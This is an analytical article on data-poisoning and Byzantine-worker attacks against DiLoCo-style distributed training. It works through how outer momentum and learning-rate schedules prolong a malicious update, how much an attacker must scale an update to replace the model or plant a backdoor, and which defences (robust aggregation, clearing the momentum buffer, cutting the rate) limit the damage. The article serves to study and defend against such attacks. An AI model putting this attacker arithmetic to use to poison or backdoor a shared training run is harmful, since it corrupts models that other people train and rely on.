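# Outer momentum and outer learning rate as amplifiers of malicious updates in low-communication training

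## How low-communication training applies an update, and where an attacker enters

Low-communication training trains one neural network on several groups of computers that exchange data only occasionally. In ordinary large-scale training, the machines share their results after every step, which requires very fast links and usually a single data centre. In low-communication training, each group of machines, or *worker*, trains its own copy of the model alone for tens or hundreds of steps. The workers then merge their changes into one shared set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and start again from there. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023).

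Workers can be on different continents and belong to different owners, so one of them may send a false change. DiLoCo's merging step uses momentum, which carries part of every change into later merges. A false change sent in a single merge therefore keeps affecting later merges, even if every worker is honest from then on. With plain averaging, it would enter the weights only once, and honest training could begin to undo it straight away.

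### One round of DiLoCo

An optimizer is a rule that turns information about a model's errors into a change of its weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far. DiLoCo runs two optimizers, one inside the other, and one *outer round* goes like this:

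1. Every worker receives the current shared weights, θ_t.
2. Each worker takes H *inner steps* alone, on its own share of the data. The inner optimizer is AdamW, a standard refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.
3. Each worker subtracts its final weights from θ_t. The difference is its *pseudo-gradient*.
4. The server, meaning whichever machine or machines do the merging, averages the pseudo-gradients into a single vector, P_t.
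5. The outer optimizer treats P_t as if it were a gradient and computes new shared weights, θ_{t+1}.

A pseudo-gradient is really a displacement, the sum of everything a worker did in H steps with the sign reversed. Subtracting it moves the shared weights towards where the worker ended up. If the outer optimizer subtracted exactly P_t, the new weights would be the plain average of the workers' weights, which is the older method of federated averaging. DiLoCo instead applies Nesterov momentum. In the notation of Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, the update is

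u_t = βu_{t−1} + P_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α(βu_t + P_t)

Here α is the *outer learning rate* and β is the *outer momentum*, with 0 ≤ β < 1. The vector u is the *momentum buffer*, which starts at zero and has one entry for each weight in the model.

Douillard and colleagues searched over the outer settings and chose α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, which they found "very robust" and used in all their experiments. Their main run trained a model of 150 million parameters for 128 outer rounds, with eight workers and H = 500. The model's final perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02. Conventional training with the same computation and data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much.

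Some later teams merge far more often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 inner steps per round by default, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) uses 24. An effect that lasts ten rounds can therefore last 240 inner steps in one setup and 5,000 in another.

### What momentum does to an update

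Each step of plain gradient descent depends only on the current gradient. This makes progress slow when the error surface is a long, narrow valley, because most of each gradient points across the valley rather than along it. Momentum instead steps along a decaying sum of past gradients, u_t. The components across the valley alternate in sign and largely cancel, while the components along it add up. In the oldest version, *heavy-ball* momentum, the step is αu_t, and the weights tend to keep moving in the same direction, like a heavy rolling ball.

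Textbook Nesterov momentum first takes an ordinary gradient step to a temporary point, then continues past it, in the direction from the previous temporary point to the new one, by a fraction β of the distance between them. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) rearrange this into the two-line form that DiLoCo uses in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*. Heavy-ball gives the newest pseudo-gradient a weight of 1 and the one before it a weight of β, while Nesterov gives them weights of 1 + β and β². Nesterov therefore reacts more strongly to the latest round and slightly less to each older one, but β still determines how slowly the older rounds fade.

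Comparing α across papers requires checking how each one fills the buffer. If the pseudo-gradient for some weight is 1 in every round and β is 0.9, a buffer that stores a plain sum, as above, goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and levels off at 10. Other papers use a weighted average, u_t = βu_{t−1} + (1−β)P_t, which levels off at 1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, note that a plain sum with a given learning rate behaves like a weighted average with that rate multiplied by 1/(1−β). DiLoCo's 0.7 would be 7 in a paper that uses averages throughout. Much of the theory on malicious workers uses averages, so a learning rate that looks cautious there can differ tenfold from one that looks cautious in a DiLoCo paper.

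A smaller discrepancy concerns where the learning rate is applied. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, states that its momentum "subtly differs" from the published formula of Sutskever and colleagues, which Douillard and colleagues cite. PyTorch multiplies by the learning rate after reading the momentum buffer, while the other form multiplies each gradient before storing it. The two agree at a fixed learning rate. If someone lowers the rate during training, PyTorch's steps shrink at once, while in the other form the gradients already in the buffer keep their old, larger scale. A commenter in the GitHub discussion *Add a note in the docs about the momentum formulation* gave this immediate reduction as the reason for PyTorch's choice. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, use the PyTorch form for their outer optimizer.

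Removing momentum would remove the memory of past updates, but it would also hurt performance. Douillard and colleagues tuned several outer optimizers and found that both plain gradient descent and Adam did poorly. They suspected that Nesterov's correction is especially useful when one "gradient" spans hundreds of steps. Kallusky and colleagues, at Meta, traced most of DiLoCo's advantage to the Nesterov step itself, which helped even with a single worker and nothing to merge. They measured compute savings of 1.5 to 2.5 times in their large-scale runs. In *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) proved for convex problems that acceleration in the outer step improves the convergence rate as a function of the number of communication rounds.

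*Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) argues for replacing the default outer optimizer with an Adam-type one when updates arrive late. Horoi and colleagues found a momentum-free merging rule that beat standard DiLoCo, which uses momentum. They then added Nesterov momentum to their rule.

### The attacker

A *Byzantine* worker is one that may send anything, whether through malice or because of a fault. In DiLoCo, such a worker can skip the inner steps and send a vector of its operator's choosing in place of its pseudo-gradient, in one round or in many. It has no access to the server, the momentum buffer or the other workers' machines. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) makes the usual assumptions that the server is trustworthy but does not know which workers are bad, and that fewer than half of them are. Karimireddy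 and colleagues also let the bad workers see everything the honest ones compute, because a defence that holds against an attacker with this knowledge also holds against one with less.

The server receives only the end result of a worker's H steps, which gives little evidence of whether the update is malicious. Honest workers that train on different data also send different vectors, so an unusual vector does not prove an attack.

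The attacker may want to ruin the model, or may want it to work well but have a hidden behaviour. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack with the second aim. The adversary prepares a compromised copy of the model in advance and then, over many iterations of fine-tuning, pushes the shared model towards answering unsafe prompts. Each participant in this setting holds one slice of the model's layers, whereas in DiLoCo each holds a full copy. The attack still shows that an attacker need not damage the model's general performance, and a hidden behaviour is harder to notice than a jump in the error.

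If updates are averaged, one malicious worker that knows the other workers' updates can set the average to any value in a single round. Suppose there are eight workers, and for one weight the seven honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 7. To make the average −5, the attacker sends −47, since (7 − 47)/8 = −5. It can do the same for every weight at once. An attacker who cannot see the honest values can guess their total, and any error in the guess is divided by eight in the average. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) makes this point for ordinary averages of gradients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves it for every fixed linear combination, so weighting the workers unequally does not help.

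A *robust aggregation rule* replaces the average with something that limits what a minority can do in one round. Applied to the eight numbers above, the common rules give these results:

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all values and divides by eight | −5.00 |
| Median | Takes the middle of the sorted values, separately for each weight | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest value for each weight, then averages | 0.97 |
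| Krum | Picks the one worker's vector that lies closest to its neighbours | 1.00 |
| Centred clipping | Starts from a reference point, shortens any vector that lies too far from it, then averages | 0.94 |

The clipping result assumes a reference point of 1.0 and a maximum distance of 0.5, so the attacker's pull of −48 shrinks to −0.5 before the division by eight. In practice, the reference point is the previous round's aggregate, and the maximum distance applies to the whole vector. The attacker cannot push the median outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05, whatever number it sends.

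These rules introduce error even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, where adding workers does not close the gap. They also show that no rule can fully exclude an attacker while honest workers disagree, because the attacker can always send something that an honest worker might have sent. The unavoidable error grows with the share of malicious workers and with the spread among honest ones. A robust rule therefore makes the malicious contribution small, but rarely zero. A *poisoned round* is one in which some malicious contribution, p, survives aggregation and becomes part of P_t. Under plain averaging, p can be as large as the attacker likes.

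DiLoCo as published uses plain averaging. Douillard and colleagues describe it as robust to several conditions, including differences between the workers' data, changes in the number of workers and lost messages, but the workers are honest in all of these. In their hardest test of lost messages, each worker's pseudo-gradient had a 50% chance of going missing, and perplexity rose by only 2.1%. The pseudo-gradients that did arrive were still honest, whereas a malicious worker would add a false one to the average.

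Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version in which workers no longer wait for one another, seems to give attackers additional openings. The server weights each worker by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and steps the worker reports, so a worker that overstated its token count would gain influence. The server can also proceed with a single worker's update if no others arrive in time, and taking the median then offers no protection because there is nothing to compare the update with. A short waiting period makes this less common. Both weaknesses are inferences from the published algorithm, which the team designed for hardware failures, where a worker stops responding or lags behind.

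### Momentum before aggregation or after it

Momentum can sit on either side of the aggregation rule. Karimireddy and colleagues and Farhadkhani and colleagues put it at the workers, before aggregation:

1. The server sends the current weights θ to every worker.
2. Each honest worker i computes a gradient g_i and updates its own running average, m_i ← βm_i + (1−β)g_i.
3. Each honest worker sends m_i. A Byzantine worker sends anything.
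4. The server applies a robust rule F to what it has received and takes the step θ ← θ − αF(m_1, …, m_n).

Xu and colleagues put it at the server, after aggregation:

1. The server sends the current weights θ to every worker.
2. Each honest worker computes a gradient g_i and sends it. A Byzantine worker sends anything.
3. The server applies a robust rule to get a single vector, P = F(g_1, …, g_n).
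4. The server updates its buffer, u ← βu + P, and takes the step θ ← θ − α(βu + P).

Xu and colleagues' procedure becomes exactly DiLoCo's outer step if pseudo-gradients replace gradients and the plain average replaces F. Designers put momentum at the workers to make honest messages more alike, so that a malicious one is harder to hide, and at the server so that workers need not store anything between rounds, which suits devices that join and leave training.

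DiLoCo's workers keep AdamW's internal state between rounds, including a running average of gradients. This average is not worker-side momentum in the sense used here. With the usual AdamW settings it reaches back only about ten inner steps in a 500-step round, and the worker does not send it. The worker sends only its displacement in the current round. The only running total of pseudo-gradients from different rounds is the server's buffer u. The server adds each P_t to u after aggregation, along with any p that got through.

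## How long one poisoned round keeps moving the weights

Once p is in the buffer, the update rule determines how far it pushes the weights in each later round. The honest workers react to this push because they train from the displaced weights, and their reaction determines how much of the displacement survives. It is easiest to calculate the push first, ignoring that reaction, and add the reaction afterwards.

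### The push on its own

Imagine two runs that are identical except that p enters one of them in a single round. The update rule is linear, so the difference between the runs obeys the same two equations, with p as the only input. In the poisoned round the buffers come to differ by p, and the weights by α(βp + p) = α(1+β)p. (Strictly, the shift is −α(1+β)p, because the outer optimizer subtracts pseudo-gradients. Distances below count as positive in the direction of the push.)

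One round later nothing new enters, and the difference between the buffers has shrunk to βp. The weights move by a further αβ × βp = αβ²p. In the k-th round after the poisoned one, they move by αβ^(k+1)p. The total is

α(1+β)p + α(β² + β³ + β⁴ + …)p = αp/(1−β).

With DiLoCo's usual α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the poison moves the weights by 1.33p in the attacker's only round, 0.567p in the next and 0.510p in the one after. The total over all rounds is 7p, and 81% of it comes after the attacker's round. This share, the *tail*, equals β² for any α.

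| β | Total push at α = 0.7 | Share arriving after the poisoned round | Rounds for the tail to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7p | 0% | – |
| 0.5 | 1.4p | 25% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3p | 49% | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 7.0p | 81% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 14.0p | 90% | 13.5 |

At β = 0.9, the tail halves about every 3,300 inner steps with H = 500 inner steps per round, and about every 200 with H = 30. Roughly 90% of the total push has been applied by 20 rounds after the attack. In a run of 128 rounds, like DiLoCo's main experiment, almost any poisoned round has time to deliver most of its push. Only the last few rounds do not, and poison in the final round delivers just the first 19%.

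An operator who notices the attack at once and restores the previous weights must also restore or clear the momentum buffer. Otherwise, later rounds will still apply the remaining 5.67p. A robust aggregation rule in those rounds does not remove this tail, because it filters only incoming updates and the poisoned update is already in the buffer.

### Amplified compared with what?

Whether momentum amplifies the attack depends on what it is compared with. If a team keeps α = 0.7 and removes momentum, p moves the weights by 0.7p in total. Relative to that baseline, momentum makes the total movement ten times larger and the first step 1.9 times larger.

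But momentum scales honest updates by the same factor, so it moves the attack ten times as far in weight space without making the attacker ten times stronger relative to the other workers. In the earlier example with eight workers, the attacker turned an average of 1 into −5 for one weight, so p was −6. With momentum, an honest average of 1 eventually moves the weight by 7, and the attack moves it by 42 in the opposite direction. Without momentum, they move it by 0.7 and 4.2. In both cases, one poisoned round cancels six rounds of honest progress if the honest pseudo-gradients keep pointing the same way.

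Another baseline is a plain outer optimizer with the same *effective outer learning rate*, α/(1−β), which is 7 here. This comparison is natural because Khaled and colleagues found in their convergence bounds that a momentum-adjusted learning rate plays a similar role to the outer learning rate in training without momentum. The plain optimizer would also move the weights by 7p, but all in the poisoned round, so momentum delays most of the movement without adding to the total.

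Dropping momentum while keeping α fixed thus reduces the push from a poisoned round, but it also slows training wherever successive pseudo-gradients agree. Raising α enough to recover the speed would also restore the push. It may not be possible to raise α that far, because a learning rate of 7 without momentum can make the outer loop unstable, depending on how strongly the honest workers respond to a displacement.

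### How honest workers respond

Take one direction in weight space and suppose that the loss along it is a parabola with curvature h. If the weights are displaced by e from the bottom, one inner step of plain gradient descent multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, where η is the inner learning rate. After H steps a worker has removed the fraction

λ = 1 − (1 − ηh)^H.

*Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (Topollai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the *effective progress*. It is near 0 in flat directions, where honest training barely corrects a displacement, and near 1 in directions where the workers undo almost all of it within a round. It also depends on the length of the round, so a direction with λ = 0.1 at H = 500 has a λ of only about 0.006 at H = 30.

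The honest workers' pseudo-gradient now contains a correction, λe. Substituting it into the update rule gives

e_{t+1} = [1 − α(1+β)λ]e_t − αβ²u_{t−1}

u_t = λe_t + βu_{t−1}

Sharma and colleagues write this as a two-by-two *transition matrix* that acts on the pair (e, u), with rows [1 − α(1+β)λ, −αβ²] and [λ, β]. Their analysis also covers an extra vector added to the pseudo-gradient, which enters the weights with the factor −α(1+β) and the buffer with the factor 1, as p does. Their extra vector is harmless because it is the pseudo-gradient that honest workers produce at a checkpoint that is not a minimum. The algebra is the same for a malicious vector, and e can stand for the difference between a poisoned run and a clean one.

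How fast the deviation dies depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix, the factors by which its natural motions shrink each round. They solve

μ² − (1+β)(1−αλ)μ + β(1−αλ) = 0.

If (1+β)²(1−αλ) is smaller than 4β, and αλ is below 1, the two solutions are a complex pair. The weights then swing back and forth around the clean run. The two members of the pair have the same size, and their product is β(1−αλ), so the swings shrink by a factor of

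√(β(1−αλ))

per round. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 this holds for every λ above about 0.004. Topollai and colleagues likewise describe oscillation as the typical regime at high outer momentum.

The weights swing because the buffer accumulates each round's honest correction while the weights are displaced. These corrections first cancel what is left of p in the buffer, then build up momentum in the opposite direction. That momentum remains when the weights reach their proper place, so they overshoot.

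### Three directions worked through

The table shows the deviation from the clean run, in multiples of p, for α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Round 1 is the poisoned round. The λ = 0 column repeats the push without correction.

| Round | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 1.72 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.36 | 1.93 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 2.87 | 2.77 | 1.96 | −0.20 |
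| 8 | 4.29 | 3.82 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 5.22 | 4.13 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 5.83 | 3.94 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| 21 | 6.31 | 3.29 | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| 31 | 6.76 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 41 | 6.92 | 0.43 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

When honest workers fully correct an error within a round (λ = 1), only 0.04p remains by round 5. The swings shrink by a factor of 0.52 per round. The later effect stays small because the first honest correction outweighs what p left in the momentum buffer.

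At λ = 0.1, the weights keep moving in the attacker's direction until round 4. They return to the clean run's values around round 11 and overshoot them by 0.68p in round 16. The decay factor here is 0.915 per round, close to that of the uncorrected tail.

At λ = 0.01, the deviation triples after the attack, peaking at 4.13p in round 12. It stays above its first-round size until round 33, about 16,000 inner steps after the attack if H is 500. In flatter directions, the deviation grows larger and lasts longer. For λ = 0.001, the same recurrence gives a peak near 6.1p, and the deviation is still 3.8p a hundred rounds after the attack.

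The honest response also changes the comparison with training without momentum. The "summed square" in the next table is the squared deviation added up over all rounds, in units of p². It depends on both how far the weights stray and for how long.

| λ | Outer settings | Largest deviation | Summed square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α = 0.7, β = 0.9 | 1.33p | 1.9 |
| 1 | α = 0.7, no momentum | 0.70p | 0.5 |
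| 1 | α = 7, no momentum | grows without limit | – |
| 0.1 | α = 0.7, β = 0.9 | 1.96p | 25 |
| 0.1 | α = 0.7, no momentum | 0.70p | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | α = 7, no momentum | 7.00p | 54 |
| 0.01 | α = 0.7, β = 0.9 | 4.13p | 334 |
| 0.01 | α = 0.7, no momentum | 0.70p | 35 |
| 0.01 | α = 7, no momentum | 7.00p | 363 |

At the same α, momentum makes the summed square between 3.5 and 9.5 times larger in these three directions. At the same effective rate, momentum makes the summed square smaller, and the plain optimizer fails altogether at λ = 1. The stability condition of Sharma and colleagues explains this failure. Without momentum, αλ has to stay below 2, so a learning rate of 7 works only where honest workers remove less than about 29% of an error per round. With β = 0.9, the limit on αλ is 1.36, and α = 0.7 keeps αλ below that in every direction. A plain optimizer at the same effective rate is therefore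 a useful comparison in flat directions, but it couldn't train a model that has some directions with λ near 1.

Momentum also speeds up recovery from the poisoned round. At λ = 0.01 and α = 0.7, plain steps leave a deviation of 0.7p that takes about 99 rounds to halve. With momentum, the deviation grows much larger, but the honest corrections accumulate in the buffer just as p did. From round 40 onwards, the run with momentum is closer to its clean counterpart than the plain run is to its own.

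### Why Nesterov's form recovers faster

With heavy-ball momentum, most of this repair would be slower. The product of the eigenvalues is then β, so the error in every oscillating direction shrinks by a factor of √β per round (0.949 at β = 0.9), however thoroughly the honest workers correct it.

*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) identified this as a general drawback of outer momentum. The directions in which the inner steps make the most progress can become the slowest in the outer loop. Even when a worker has removed an error completely, old pseudo-gradients in the momentum buffer keep pushing the weights past the target. Nesterov's rule reduces the problem by giving the newest pseudo-gradient extra weight, which introduces the factor 1−αλ into the decay.

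Nesterov recovers faster than heavy-ball mainly in the directions that honest training already corrects well. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, a deviation where λ = 1 halves in about one round with Nesterov and in about 13 with heavy-ball. Twenty rounds after an attack, the heavy-ball run would still be swinging by about 0.3p, while the Nesterov run would have nearly returned to normal. Where λ = 0.01, the decay factors are 0.945 for Nesterov and 0.949 for heavy-ball, so the choice hardly matters.

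Agarwala also found an outer learning rate at which this damping problem disappears for directions with λ near 1. That analysis uses an averaged buffer, so its outer rate ν corresponds to α/(1−β), and the special value ν = 1/(1−β) is α = 1 in DiLoCo's notation. At λ = 1, the deviation then goes from 1.9p to −0.9p to zero. The initial deviation is larger than at α = 0.7, but it is gone two rounds later. The more general effect of α and its schedule on the damage is a separate question, because a higher α increases both the push and the correction.

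### Random noise and a chosen vector

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary noise. Honest workers see random batches of data, so their pseudo-gradients vary, and in the quadratic model they vary more when the weights are further from the minimum. The outer optimizer carries this noise into later rounds, where it can push the weights away from the minimum and so create more noise. Training is stable only if this feedback dies out.

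Their *noise gain* is the total squared error that a random shock in one round causes in all later rounds. In one direction, this is the summed square in the table above. The *noise budget* is the factor by which the honest noise could grow before the loop sustained itself, so a larger gain means a smaller budget. By their Proposition 2, raising β at fixed α never lowers the noise gain or enlarges the noise budget, in any number of dimensions. In one dimension with αλ = 1, the largest relative variance that the outer loop can tolerate falls from 1 without momentum towards 0.2 as β approaches 1.

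The proof expresses the response to a shock as a power series with one coefficient per round. Momentum enters this series only through the polynomial (1+β)w − βw². Sharma and colleagues show that substituting a certain function for w in the polynomial for a higher β gives the polynomial for a lower β. This function maps the unit disc into itself and zero to zero. Such a substitution cannot increase the sum of the squared coefficients, by Littlewood's subordination principle, a classical theorem of complex analysis.

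That argument holds for every input vector, random or not, so it also covers a single malicious p. In the averaged model, raising β with α fixed never reduces the summed squared deviation after one poisoned round. This is the most general sense in which outer momentum amplifies an attack. The result applies only to the sum, however, and at λ = 0.01 the deviation in a given late round can still be smaller with momentum. It also doesn't apply if a team lowers α as it raises β.

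An attacker's most important advantage over random noise is being able to choose the direction of the deviation. In a model with 150 million weights, a random vector has only about 1/12,000 of its length along any given direction, while an attacker can put all of it there. The flat directions are the obvious choice if the attacker can find them, because the deviation lasts longest there.

An attacker who takes part in many rounds can also push in the same direction each time. Under a constant push of size p, the weights come to rest where the honest correction λe balances p, at a distance of p/λ. This distance does not depend on α or β, so outer momentum changes the path the weights take but not their final offset. At λ = 0.01, the offset is 100p with or without momentum. Independent shocks of typical size p in every round partly cancel, so their typical deviation is smaller, at about 18p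 with momentum and 6p without it when α = 0.7.

An attacker who knows the outer settings could exploit the swings by reversing the push in time with them, about every 12 rounds at λ = 0.1. The deviation could then reach about 21p, whereas with a plain optimizer at the same α it could never exceed 10p. This is a theoretical worst case. The attacker would need repeated access and a good estimate of λ, which differs between directions and changes during training.

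### Directions that honest training leaves alone

An attack's effects can last even without outer momentum. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) tracked the difference δ between the weights with and without an attack in plain federated averaging. Between attacks, each honest worker's inner steps multiply δ by a product of factors (I − ηH), where H is the curvature matrix for the current batch, and the server averages the results. In one direction, this is the transition matrix with α = 1 and β = 0, and δ shrinks to 1−λ times its size each round. If δ lies where the curvature is zero, the honest steps do not change it.

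Sun and colleagues tested the explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In each attack round, five malicious devices joined five honest ones and trained the model to mislabel a chosen image. The researchers then estimated how strongly the curvature of the honest devices' loss acted on δ. The estimate was 3.56 for the first attack, in round 5, and the mislabelling soon disappeared. It was 0.07 or less for the nine later attacks, and the mislabelling persisted until the next attack.

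By itself, that comparison is weak because round 5 comes very early in training, when the weights change quickly for other reasons. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers altered the attack to favour low-curvature displacements. This lowered the value in round 5 to 1.06, and the attack's effect lasted longer.

Sun and colleagues gave the attackers ten images and had the server use a median or trimmed mean. The mislabelling took between five and nine rounds to fade in most settings and more than ten in one. With a single image, it did not fade within ten rounds. These time scales are similar to those of the momentum tail, so a lasting effect in a DiLoCo run would not show that momentum was responsible. To isolate the effect of momentum, an experiment would have to poison the same round with β at zero and at 0.9.

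*BackFed* (2025), a newer benchmark of backdoor attacks, is consistent with this account. After the attack stopped, models forgot the backdoor quickly at a high server learning rate and slowly at a rate of 0.1. In the mathematical model without momentum, the deviation is multiplied by 1−αλ each round, so it lasts longer when α is small. Momentum adds to this persistence at first. In a flat direction, the honest workers' updates barely counteract the poisoned one, so the weights move by nearly the full 7p and keep most of that displacement.

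### Where the calculation stops holding

All of these figures come from the update rule and a quadratic loss, but real networks have neither fixed curvature nor independent directions. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how well such an approximation matches real training. They trained a 150-million-parameter language model and saved it after every 10% of the run. From each saved point, they trained a copy on a quadratic version of the loss and compared its progress with the real run's.

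Early in training, the approximation failed almost immediately. At a batch size of 64, starting from any saved point in the first 60% of the run, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run. From the 80% mark it lasted for 5.2% of the run, and from the 90% mark for 8.4%. In a run of 128 outer rounds, 0.3% is less than half a round and 8.4% is about eleven rounds. Late in training, the five-round recovery at λ = 1 fits inside that window. The slow rise and fall at λ = 0.01 does not, so its later rounds are best read as rough. In a single step, a large p can also move the weights out of the region where the approximation holds.

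Another gap is that Sharma and colleagues restrict their theory to plain stochastic gradient descent as the inner optimizer, while DiLoCo's workers use AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it may apply a much stronger correction in a direction that plain gradient descent would leave alone. A poisoned round can also influence later inner steps through AdamW's internal state. The push without correction does not depend on the inner optimizer, but the values of λ do, and with AdamW the curvature alone does not determine them.

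Distance in weight space is also a poor measure of harm. On a parabola, the loss rises with the curvature times the square of the displacement. For the same p, the peak at λ = 0.01 is about twice as far from the clean run as the peak at λ = 0.1, but it raises the training loss less than half as much. An attacker who wants to ruin the model therefore gains little by pushing it far in a direction that barely affects the loss, though the same direction may be ideal for a backdoor. Recovery depends on the curvature of the loss on the honest workers' data, and a displacement that leaves that loss almost unchanged can still change how the model responds to the attacker's trigger.

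## How the outer learning rate and its schedule change the damage

The figures above assume a fixed outer learning rate α. Doubling that rate doubles the effect of a poisoned round, but also doubles the effect of every honest update, including later corrections. A schedule that raises or lowers α during training changes this balance, because most of the poison reaches the weights several rounds after the attack, scaled by the rate in effect then.

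### How far an attacker must exaggerate

Plain averaging divides each worker's update by the number of workers before adding it to the weights. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how an attacker can compensate through *model replacement*. The server adds η/n times the sum of all updates to the shared weights G, where n is the total number of participants and η is the server's learning rate. An attacker who wants the next shared model to be X sends (n/η)(X − G), which the server's scaling reduces to X − G. The honest updates roughly cancel one another near convergence, so the new weights are approximately G + (X − G) = X.

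The boost an attacker needs, n/η, falls as the server's learning rate η rises. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 100 participants and η = 1 in their image experiments, and about 80,000 participants and η = 800 in their word-prediction experiments, so the attacker needed a boost of about 100 in both.

In DiLoCo with eight workers, the server divides each worker's update by eight and, in the same round, multiplies it by α(1+β), where α is the outer learning rate and β is the outer momentum. At the usual settings of α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, this multiplier is 1.33, so an attacker must scale its update by 8/1.33, or about 6, to replace the model in one round. The required factor falls to 4.2 at α = 1 with the same momentum, and rises to 11.4 at α = 0.7 without momentum.

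Momentum then complicates the attack, because the buffer keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. If honest training does not counteract this push, the weights move 5.3 times as far as the attacker intended, which could ruin a backdoor that depends on precise weights. An attacker who can wait for the weights to settle can instead aim for their final position, which requires a boost of only 8/7. In directions that honest workers leave alone, a malicious update therefore needs to be only slightly longer than the change it is meant to cause.

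For exact replacement, the attacker must also account for momentum already in the buffer. The attacker cannot read the buffer, but every worker receives the new shared weights each round. Anyone who knows α and β can reconstruct the buffer from how those weights change.

A server can limit the length of each update, but this protects less when the outer rate is higher. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) explains that an attacker who needs a boost of b and must stay within a length of M has to find a backdoored model within M/b of the current weights. In the eight-worker example, raising α from 0.7 to 1 increases that distance from M/6 to M/4.2.

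### A rate that changes while the tail arrives

Let α_s be the outer rate in the poisoned round and α_{s+k} the rate k rounds later. If the buffer stores pseudo-gradients before the learning rate multiplies them, the total push without honest correction is

α_s(1+β)p + (α_{s+1}β² + α_{s+2}β³ + α_{s+3}β⁴ + …)p.

Suppose β is 0.9 and the attack comes just as the outer learning rate starts to fall linearly from 0.7 to zero over ten rounds. The poisoned round still contributes 1.33p, but the later rounds add only about 2.0p. The total is 3.3p, compared with 7p at a constant rate.

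A warm-up, in which the outer learning rate starts low and rises, offers much less protection than it seems to. If the rate climbs from 0.07 to 0.7 over ten rounds and the attack comes in the first round, the weights move by only 0.13p in that round. But the momentum buffer keeps applying the malicious update as the rate rises, so the total movement reaches 4.2p, about 97% of it after the attack round.

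These results change if the code multiplies each pseudo-gradient by the outer learning rate before adding it to the momentum buffer. A poisoned update then stays scaled by the learning rate of its own round, even if the schedule later changes that rate.

| Outer rate from the poisoned round onwards | Rate applied after storing | Rate applied before storing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.7 | 7.0p | 7.0p |
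| Falls from 0.7 to 0 over ten rounds, then training stops | 3.3p | 4.8p |
| Rises from 0.07 to 0.7 over ten rounds, then stays there | 4.2p | 0.7p |

PyTorch applies the learning rate after storing the momentum, so the middle column describes any DiLoCo run that uses PyTorch's standard optimizer. The published algorithms in *Pier* (Fan and Zhang, 2025) and *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) do the same. Both papers change the rate during training, so the order of operations matters in both.

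The order also determines whether an operator can limit the damage by cutting the rate after a poisoned round. In the PyTorch form, cutting α tenfold immediately after the round shrinks the remaining 5.67p to 0.57p, provided the rate stays low until the poison has faded. In the other form, the cut has no effect on the poison already stored.

A falling rate also weakens the corrections from honest workers. The next table uses the quadratic model from the previous section to show the deviation that remains at the end of training after an attack in the first of the last ten rounds. The rate is applied after storing, and λ is again the fraction of an error that honest workers remove in one round.

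| λ | Constant rate of 0.7 | Rate falls from 0.7 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80p | 3.31p |
| 0.01 | 4.05p | 3.06p |
| 0.1 | 0.30p | 1.36p |
| 1 | 0.00p | 0.04p |

Decaying the outer learning rate reduces the damage in the flattest directions, where later training would have corrected little of the attack anyway. At λ = 0.1, decay leaves more than four times as much of the attack in the final model as training without decay. A late cut in the outer rate can therefore reduce or increase the damage, depending on which direction the attacker chose. Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, also had such a cut.

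### Bounds on the damage

A *certified radius* is a guaranteed limit on how far an attack can move the final model. Panda and colleagues derived one for training in which an attacker can add an error of total size ρ to the combined update in every round. They measure size by adding up the absolute values of all the entries. Their Theorem 1 gives the radius as

Λ(T)(1+dc)^Λ(T) ρ,

where Λ(T) is the sum of the server's learning rates over T rounds and d is the number of weights. The constant c limits how much any one entry of the honest update can change when the model moves by one unit.

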